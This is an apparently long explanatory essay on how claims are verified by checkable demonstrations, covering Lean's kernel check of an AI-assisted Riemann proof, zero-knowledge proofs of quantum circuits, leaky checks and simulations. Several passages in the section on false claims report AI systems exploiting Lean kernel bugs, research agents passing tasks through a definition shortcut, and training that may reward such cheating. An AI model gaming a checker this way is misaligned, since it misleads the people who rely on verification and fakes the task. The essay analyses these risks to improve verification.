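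In Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks untrusted proofs (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, lecture notes, 2026). Lean has many other features that help people and AI systems write proofs, but a mistake in one of them only produces a proof that the kernel rejects. The judge therefore needs to trust the kernel rather than the proof's author.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one computer program to check another's work is not circular, because the two kinds of program are very different. An AI model is statistical and can make mistakes in any sentence, while a proof checker applies fixed rules literally. Few people would worry about circularity if a pocket calculator checked Claude's arithmetic, although the same objection would apply.

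In principle, any proof that uses the standard methods of mathematics can be written in Lean, which satisfies the completeness requirement. In practice, this used to take too much work. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* ("Proof checkers and AI") that formalizing one page of a textbook can take days or weeks. AI systems now do much of this work. Alpöge and Claude had their 17 million lines after about six weeks on the problem.

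### How mathematicians verified the Riemann proof

A day after Alpöge's announcement, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. They explain their reasons in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, had published eight days before the announcement. The criteria were that the formal statement means what it should, that the code compiles, that the code proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid.

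The first criterion is about relevance, which a kernel can't check. But the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't adjust the definition to fit what they could prove.

The definition is short enough for a mathematician to read in a minute. It covers every complex number s that satisfies three conditions:

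- the zeta function is zero at s
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any whole number n from 0 upwards, which excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on
- s is not 1, where the zeta function has no ordinary value

For every such s, the real part must be 1/2.

An author could, however, redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that a theorem with the right name proves something weaker. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code and found an exact match. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

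A dishonest author could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that users can add false ones, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. For this proof the list contained only the three standard ones:

- statements that imply each other are equal
- it is possible to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty
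- when mathematicians group things that they regard as equivalent, equivalent things end up in the same group

Kernels are software, so they can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that users therefore export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, hoping that the checkers don't share a bug. This mattered more in 2026, because AI models had become good at finding bugs in checkers, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code. A separate checker, nanoda, written in another programming language, accepted the complete proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

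Checkers that follow the same rules could still share a flaw in those rules. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, which mathematicians already rely on. Con-leche took just over three minutes.

The last precaution was to have the checkers work on an exported 62-gigabyte file that contains the raw proof and nothing that can run. Lean source code can run other programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with the check. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that had helped write the proof. A judge who distrusts that arrangement can download the files and repeat the checks on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

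In a few of the early runs, checkers failed to accept a correct proof. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker stopped without accepting or rejecting it because they didn't support one kind of definition in the code. Another checker reached its step limit on five modules, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. A judge who treated every failed run as a rejection would have wrongly rejected the proof.

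*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. That is right about the logic, but it assumes that the statement being checked is the intended one. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, raised this point while the checks were still under way, in a news report that the blog Off the Kuff quotes in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He was already 98 or 99 percent certain, but warned that people have to make sure Lean is proving what they want it to prove.

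A proof that passes all of these checks should persuade even a very skeptical judge. Suppose only one in 1,000 claimed proofs is correct, and a wrong one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Passing then raises the odds that a proof is correct from 1:999 to about 1,000:1.

### Proofs without an agreed check

The abc conjecture shows what can happen when experts have to check a proof by reading it. It concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture is, roughly, that the product of the different primes dividing a, b or c is rarely much smaller than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32.

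In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician in Kyoto, announced a proof of the abc conjecture based on a large theory he had developed himself. Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, believed they had found a flaw that undermined both the proof and the theory. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* ("A new geometry"), most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory faulty, hardly any expert will discuss the matter, and Mochizuki and Stix refuse to talk to journalists. Mochizuki is still working on the theory fourteen years after the announcement.

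Both sides consist of highly capable mathematicians who find their own reading convincing, so an outsider cannot tell from this who is right. A formal proof that several checkers accepted would settle the argument in Mochizuki's favor. The lack of one is much weaker evidence against him, because for most of this period formalizing a theory of that size would have taken enormous work.

In 2020 Scholze asked people who work on formalization for help with one of his own proofs, because too few people knew the subject well enough to check it. According to Spektrum, they took half a year to confirm that the proof was correct.

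A more direct comparison comes from Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who released an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day that Alpöge's proof appeared. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, called it credible and free of major gaps. It runs to 940 pages, a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's code. Alpöge's Lean proof was checked within a day, while mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft after more than a week. Masullo himself said the draft was not ready for submission, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to him. But even a polished manuscript of that length would have taken experts far longer than a day to check.

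### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

So far the claimant has handed over all the evidence, but sometimes he has a good reason to withhold some of it. In March 2026, researchers at Google announced that they knew how to break a widely used form of encryption with a much smaller quantum computer than earlier estimates had required. Publishing the method might help attackers, but if they had published no evidence, everyone would have had to trust Google. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that unsupported estimates can do damage, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence. The researchers therefore used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a judge that a claim is true without revealing the evidence behind it.

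In a standard illustration, a color-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him. A claimant says they have different colors. The judge puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he did. If she can see a difference, she will always know. If the balls are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge has excellent evidence that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know what they are.

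This method is complete, and it is sound except for a tiny chance that someone without the hidden knowledge guesses correctly. It works because the judge's question is unpredictable and only someone with that knowledge can reliably answer it.

Google's claim concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies as well as web traffic and electronic passports. It uses a curve whose points can be "added" to give other points on it. Adding a point to itself a secret number of times is easy, but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible for an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm, from the 1990s, would let a large enough quantum computer recover it, but how large the computer must be is still an open question.

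*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes two quantum circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for breaking elliptic curve cryptography. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made from hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the computation takes.

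Nobody was going to question Google live, as the color-blind judge did, so the researchers needed a proof they could publish once and anyone could check later. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic makes this possible by deriving the test questions from a digital fingerprint of the claimant's own submission. If the claimant alters the circuit, the tests change, so she can't design a circuit to work only on the inputs it will be tested on. She can still try many circuits in private until one happens to get easy tests, so there must be enough tests to make this hopeless. The researchers tested their hidden circuits this way, then used software called SP1 to prove cryptographically that the testing program had run and given the reported result.

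Like the spot checks on the conference schedule, random tests can miss a rare error. A circuit that failed on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass 1,000 random tests. The researchers claimed only approximate correctness.

The zero-knowledge proof also covered only part of the attack. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the hidden circuits perform point addition, the step that an attack repeats many times. Working out the resources needed for a full attack requires ordinary analysis of Shor's algorithm. The estimates that an attack would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and only minutes assume an error rate of one in 1,000 and a particular layout of qubits on a chip. The proof gives no evidence about whether such a machine exists or when somebody will build one.

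Soundness also depended on the software. The first version could accept invalid circuits because of a bug, which the next section covers and the researchers fixed in April. Better evidence for their claim came about two months after the announcement, when André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar resource requirements and a slightly lower gate count.

Schrottenloher's paper also showed how briefly the secrecy had delayed others. He had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which described a way to make multiplication more space-efficient. Gidney now thinks that researchers should simply publish such results, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals that one exists. Rivals then learn that the problem is worth working on, and criminals learn whom to threaten. These objections to secrecy don't count against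 using zero-knowledge proofs to check claims.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

A zero-knowledge proof is designed to convince the judge that a claim is true without explaining why. The Riemann proof had much the same effect, even though it was fully public. Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* ("Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis"). Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it (Mint, 2026). His work with AI on the problem had produced more than 250,000 pages. Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

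Mathematicians had made similar complaints in September, when OpenAI released a 166-page AI-written solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They accepted the solution as correct largely because its Lean version compiled. But in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Maynard said extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

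None of this is a reason to doubt the proofs. A judge who wants to know only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true has an answer, and reading the 17 million lines himself would make it less reliable if he trusted his reading over the kernel's check. Mathematicians usually want more. In an interview in March, Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. Mathematicians can't learn from a proof checker's pass what the new idea is or where else it might work.

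Understanding can come later, sometimes quickly. The day after Alpöge posted his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Andy Jiang gave a geometric account of it, also found using AI (*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, 2026). Tao then worked out a version with as little specialist machinery as possible. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can be split back into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three inputs share one output. He still had to confirm one crucial step by calculation, because he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it worked.

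People can come to understand longer proofs too. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Work on the proof of the full hypothesis began within hours of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into 14 components. The hard part is an estimate about sums over primes, from which the hypothesis follows by more familiar methods. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

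A successful computer check isn't enough to win the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider awarding the prize.

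## How a false claim can pass a check

The argument for demonstrations depends on no claimant being able to get a false claim past the check (premise 3) and on the judge being able to tell that the check bears on the claim (premise 4). Problems with both premises emerged in 2026, even with checks that experts had designed carefully. A false claim can pass for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: the checker is faulty, the check establishes something other than the claim, or the claimant tries so often that one attempt succeeds by luck.

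### Two checkers accept a false disproof

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is about a procedure that can start from any positive whole number. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. You then repeat this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

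On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the separately written checker that later helped to verify the Riemann proof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar had found a bug in the kernel and used it to help launch his company, which relies on a different checker that he co-wrote.

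Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so until the fix, the same bug could have produced both a proof and a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis.

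Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of data definition. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug. Its developer had fixed the bug a week before, but the disproof passed a week-old copy that still had it. The old nanoda wrongly allowed the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never checked, so the same file passed both programs. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore advised people who check untrusted proofs to update both.

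Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs, according to a security notice on Openwall (2026). Patrick Hulin had already found another bug with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026) announced the fix three days before Kumar published. Hulin's bug did not affect people who used Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, which runs the author's code in isolation and checks only the raw proof it produces. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026), from August 10, list six fixes for known or possible soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Only two of the six bugs could get a false proof past Comparator, and running an outside checker as well was a defense against those.

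*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

Some false proofs pass without a kernel bug, and the judge can catch them by following the standard precautions. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a one-screen Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two ways to evaluate a certain text operation, and they gave different results in an extreme case. The "proof" passed only because it made Lean rely on its compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, as well as its kernel. A judge who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth axiom beside the three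 standard ones.

Fixing a checker removes only the bugs that someone has reported. Anyone who relied on an older version also has to recheck the earlier proofs, because a pass from a faulty version is only as trustworthy as the proof's author.

### A forged proof about quantum circuits

Google's researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing their quantum circuits, that they had efficient ones for one step of an attack on encryption. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof that it had an even better circuit, though no such circuit existed.

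One of Google's circuits used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other used 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. The forged proof reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* says that the circuit behind it used almost six million Toffoli gates and included operations impossible on a quantum computer. A count of zero is suspicious, but the forger could have reported a believable number instead.

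The cryptography worked as intended, but Google's testing program was faulty. It did not fully validate its input, so it could miscount gates and miss forbidden operations. A judge who checked the forgery with Google's original code would have found the proof valid, even though it did not establish the claim that mattered.

After the forgery, a pass from the original program was hardly evidence of anything, though the forgery did not show that Google's own claim was false. Before anyone knew about the faults, a false claim seemed to have almost no chance of passing. Afterwards, the chance was close to 1 for a claimant who knew how to exploit them. Until Google patched the program, the judge had only Google's reputation to rely on.

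Trail of Bits found the faults only because Google had released the testing program and clear instructions for using it, which is a good reason to make a check public even when the evidence has to stay secret. A public check still requires trust, though. Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof shifts trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

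### The Navier–Stokes proof and the question experts cared about

A false belief can also result when the checker works perfectly. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

acceleration of a bit of fluid = effect of friction + effect of pressure + outside force

The outside force could be gravity, for example, or zero. The famous question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so blowup would mean the equations sometimes fail to describe them.

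The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, and the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem description in 2000. His *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* asks for a proof of any one of four statements. In A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with limited energy lasts forever. A and C are about a fluid filling all of space, and B and D are about a flow that repeats in every direction. Fefferman explained that he wanted to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

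A and C could both be true. Perhaps a fluid left to itself always stays smooth, and only a specially designed force can make it blow up. So although a proof of C would count under the official scheme, it would not settle what happens when there is no force.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in 88 hours and that putting it into Lean took another 17. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a slender spinning column of fluid that shrinks as it speeds up. At time τ before the blowup, the column's radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number smaller than 1/100. Each time τ shrinks by a factor of a million, the speed grows at least a thousandfold. The energy stays finite because the column's volume shrinks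 faster than the square of its speed grows.

The force comes from rearranging the equation:

outside force = acceleration − effect of friction − effect of pressure

For any flow, this formula gives a force that would produce it. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth. The terms on the right become infinite as the blowup approaches, so they have to cancel almost perfectly. OpenAI's construction does this by adding rapid ripples around the column, which carry momentum to where the equation would otherwise require an infinite force.

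Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. The University of Chicago mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved." OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so without a force it would never move. Within two weeks, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved, in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, that a flow of this kind can't blow up if the force is analytic, which means that its values in any small region determine it everywhere nearby. A force of zero is analytic, so using a force to set the column spinning and then switching it off wouldn't produce the blowup. The blowup needs a force that is smooth but not analytic. Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric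 Navier-Stokes flows*, then proved the same for another class of forces. These theorems don't rule out blowup without a force in other kinds of flow.

The proof is correct and proves what the official statement asked for, and Howlett undersells the result by calling it a loophole. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician who had spent years developing the approach with a force, pointed out to him that some outside force acts on every known fluid. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote part of the proof to make it readable and called OpenAI's work a major advance on the prize problem.

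A judge can draw a false conclusion from a proof that passed a check. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), opens with the claim that fluid motion under these equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Neither that opening paragraph nor the paper's abstract mentions an outside force, which first appears in the paper's introduction. Someone who read only the opening and saw that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force, which nobody had shown.

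### Why a person still has to read the statement

A kernel confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. It would accept a proof of the statement "every prime number between 24 and 28 is even," which is true because there are no primes between 24 and 28. Logicians call such statements vacuous.

A formula in Lean can also mean something different from the familiar one it resembles. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2 ÷ 0 as 0, so that every expression has a value. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) ran automatic tests for such problems on published collections of Lean statements. The tests produced 4,833 warnings, and the researchers proved that 399 of the problems were real.

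AI systems also find definitions that make a task easier. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that, in one group of AI research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition.

Software can catch some bad statements before a person reads them. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in formal claims about a game. The Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit of the statements flagged all six vacuous ones. But the procedure missed every error planted in the game's rules, and it did not detect when a theorem referred to the wrong goal. Catching those errors requires someone who knows what the rules and the goal were supposed to be.

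A second AI system can write its own formal version of the claim, and Lean can check that the two versions are equivalent. This catches mistakes that only one system makes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this method on formal descriptions of what programs should do, about half of which were flawed, and found seven runs in which a flawed description passed. In three runs the second version reproduced the bug, in two it reused a faulty definition, and in two no program could satisfy either version, so the two were trivially equivalent.

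The best protection is a statement that experts settled before the claimant began work, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but even that has limits. Fefferman's statement had been public for 26 years, and anyone who read it could see that it allowed a force. A judge can learn what OpenAI proved by reading the statement carefully, but he still has to decide whether that was the question he wanted answered.

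### Many attempts at a leaky check

Suppose a check is relevant and mostly sound, but a false claim has a small chance *s* of passing on each attempt. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *s*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *N* of them fail is (1 − *s*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*

With *s* = 0.001, a false claim has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows how this affects the posterior probability of a claim with a 1% prior when true claims always pass and the judge sees only the successful attempt.

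| Attempts | A false claim passes | Likelihood ratio | A 1% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 20 | 2% | 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

Ten thousand attempts used to be a lot of work. OpenAI's agents could have made that many at a rate of one each.

The formula can also be too optimistic. A claimant who learns from each failure gets better at passing, so *s* rises. A persistent bug in the checker is the extreme case. An innocent mistake is very unlikely to trigger it, but a claimant who has found it can use it every time, so *s* is 1 until somebody repairs the checker.

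Training an AI model can amount to a search of this kind. Lean can grade every proof automatically, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If a false proof earns the reward, training strengthens the tendency to look for bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs because researchers asked them to or found some while trying to earn a reward.

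A judge can defend against this by making the check stricter, but to keep 1,000 attempts below a 1% chance of success he needs *s* to be about one in 100,000. He can ask how many attempts the claimant made, although a dishonest claimant will lie. It is usually better to give the successful attempt a second test that the claimant has not seen. If the first pass was luck, the attempt has only a 0.1% chance of passing again, which reduces the overall chance of success from 63% to 0.06%.

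Random tests reliably catch a circuit that fails often, but they can miss one that fails rarely. Google's program tried each circuit on 9,024 random inputs. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs passes all of them with a probability of about 4 in 10^40, so even a trillion trillion private attempts would almost certainly not produce a pass. But a circuit that fails on only one input in 10,000 has about a 41% chance of passing on the first attempt.

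### When a second checker helps

The usual answer to worries about faulty checkers is to use more than one, as with the Riemann proof. How much a second checker adds depends on this calculation:

chance that both accept a false proof = chance that one accepts it × chance that the other then accepts it too

If each checker accepts one in 1,000 false proofs and their errors are independent, both accept one in a million. But if the second checker accepts half of the false proofs that the first accepts, both accept one in 2,000, which is only half the error rate of a single checker.

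Two checkers' errors are independent if knowing that one accepted a false proof makes it no more likely that the other did too. The bugs Lean's developers fixed in July and August show how often this holds. The August cases come from Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 (2026).

| Fault in Lean's official kernel | Did it affect nanoda? |
|---|---|
| Skipped check on a data definition (the Collatz case) | No, but the same file exploited a separate bug in an old version |
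| Wrong test of whether something counts as a statement | Yes, nanoda accepted the same false proof |
| Misuse of stored results from earlier comparisons | No, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Memory corruption in the software that runs Lean programs | No, nanoda doesn't use that software |

In the Collatz case, nanoda failed because of a bug unrelated to the one in Lean's official kernel. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a sharp criticism of Lean, wrongly attributes this failure to weaknesses that the checkers shared. Another checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its author had copied that part of the design. The August fault, which caused both the kernel and nanoda to wrongly accept a proof, is a better example of the shared weakness the paper criticizes.

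Checkers are less likely to fail in the same way when different people write them from the rules of the logic instead of from each other's code, and when they run on different supporting software. A kernel can be short enough for experts to read every line and still depend on software that nobody on the project wrote. The August release required a newer version of an outside arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

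A hostile claimant can defeat checkers whose bugs are unrelated, because he can look for a bug in each and combine them in one proof. The judge then depends on those bugs being hard to find, and they can become easier to find in every checker at once. Nanoda's bug became public only a week before the kernel's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that AI models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

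A simple formula shows how shared flaws limit what extra checkers can do. Let *c* be the chance that a false proof exploits a flaw common to all the checkers. Otherwise each of *k* checkers accepts it independently with probability *s*. The chance that it passes them all is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*^*k*

Suppose *s* = 0.001, *c* = 0.0001, and one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct. A proof that passes one checker is then about 48% likely to be correct, and a proof that passes two is about 91% likely to be. Adding more checkers, even a hundred, barely raises that figure. To raise it further, the judge has to reduce *c*, for example by using a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, such as Breitner's con-leche.

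A judge can't reduce the risk of accepting a false proof to zero. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that every Lean proof depends on the assumption that Lean's logic never leads to a contradiction, which a logic of this strength can't prove about itself. But this is a judge's smallest concern, because mathematicians have good reason to accept that assumption and the bugs of 2026 were mistakes in software.

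### How much public scrutiny adds

People can also look for signs of cheating that a kernel misses. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet on whether they will succeed. Max, who has about eight years of experience with formal verification, bets that within a year somebody will post an AI-generated Lean proof of an important result, and that the proof will be wrong but still pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools for the Mathlib Initiative, bets against it.

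Max and Thomas agree that AI systems will find more bugs and use them to cheat. Max thinks training will produce models that are good at fooling both the checker and its human reviewers. Thomas thinks cheating leaves traces, because every exploit of a kernel bug has to appear in the exported proof. The exported proof can't run any code, so investigators can safely examine it in as many ways as they like. For instance, when someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

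The Collatz case supports Thomas's view, since anyone who reviewed that proof, including Claude, could see the cheat. But he worries about a small exploit in a very large proof, and AI systems can easily write 100 million lines. Kumar had also chosen a famous problem, which guaranteed that experts would look closely. A false proof that an ordinary company's software is secure would probably attract no reviewers, especially if everybody expected its conclusion.

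## Simulations and programs the judge can run

For some claims, the judge doesn't need a proof because he can run a program and count what happens. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, which the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant published in September 1990. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat, then lets you switch to the other closed door. Vos Savant said you should switch, because switching wins two thirds of the time.

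Most people think two closed doors must have equal chances of hiding the prize. Tierney (1991) reports in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* that vos Savant estimated she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her, and that close to 1,000 were signed with a PhD. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, urged her to admit her error but later apologized.

Vos Savant was right. Your first choice is wrong two times in three. Whenever it is wrong, the host has to open the only other door with a goat, so the car is behind the door you can switch to.

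That explanation doesn't convince everybody. In *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, Andrew Vazsonyi (1999) describes telling the answer in 1995 to his friend Paul Erdős, one of the most famous mathematicians of the century. Erdős said it was impossible. Vazsonyi drew a diagram of the possible outcomes, which didn't help, and an hour later Erdős came back irritated that nobody had told him the reason. Vazsonyi then simulated the game 100,000 times on a computer. Switching won about two thirds of the games, and Erdős was "reluctantly convinced". He still didn't understand why until a few days later, when another mathematician, Ron Graham, gave him an explanation that Vazsonyi couldn't follow.

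In a second account, *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, Vazsonyi says he had seen verbal arguments convince many people, some that they should switch and others that it made no difference. Counting wins favors the true answer. Suppose a judge plays 100 games, always switches and wins 67. The likelihood ratio for "switching wins two thirds" over "switching wins half" is

(2/3)^67 × (1/3)^33 ÷ (1/2)^100 ≈ 363

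A judge who gave vos Savant's answer a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 79%, and a second 100 games with the same result would raise that to above 99.9%. Small trials give much weaker evidence. When Monty Hall himself played the game with Tierney, switching won eight games out of ten and staying won four out of ten. Together those results favor vos Savant's answer by only about 5 to 1.

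After 100,000 games, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the program could still be wrong or rigged. A dishonest claimant could write one that simply prints "67%". Erdős relied on a program that his friend had written. But the rules of this game are fully known and take only four steps to program, so a judge who trusts nobody can write his own version:

1. Put the car behind a random door.
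2. Pick a door at random.
3. Open a door that is neither the picked door nor the one with the car.
4. Switch to the remaining door and count a win if the car is there.

He can also do without a computer and use three playing cards.

### Verification and validation

Engineers separately check whether a simulation program correctly computes the model its author had in mind (*verification*) and whether that model matches the world (*validation*). When a demonstration is a simulation, checking its relevance means validating the model.

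Hall showed why the difference matters. After those 20 games he read vos Savant's column again and noticed that it didn't require the host to offer a switch every time. He then opened the contestant's door at once whenever it hid a goat, and offered a switch only when the contestant had already picked the car. He won the next eight rounds. The correct answer depends on the host's rule:

| What the host does | How often switching wins |
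|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat and offers a switch | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random, and it happens to hide a goat | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only if the contestant has picked the car | Never |

A programmer can simulate any of these rules without a mistake, and can change one rule to another by editing a line or two. The answer Sachs defended is correct if the host opens doors at random. Tierney reports that on the real show Hall usually didn't offer the switch, so even a perfect simulation of the puzzle would have been a poor guide for contestants.

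To verify a program, the judge can read the code, have someone rewrite it independently, or try a case with a known answer. With 100 doors and a host who reveals 98 goats, for instance, switching should win 99% of the time. None of these checks can validate the model, because two programmers who start from the same wrong rule will get the same wrong answer. To validate it, the judge has to compare it with what it is supposed to describe, for example by watching old episodes of the show or by using the model to forecast events that haven't happened yet.

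### Choosing assumptions to get a result

Validation is much harder when the model covers the world economy over several centuries. The *social cost of carbon* is the damage that one extra ton of carbon dioxide will do, in today's money. Governments use it to decide how strictly to limit emissions. Many estimates come from DICE, a simulation of the climate and the economy that the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Its code is public, and a judge can run it in seconds.

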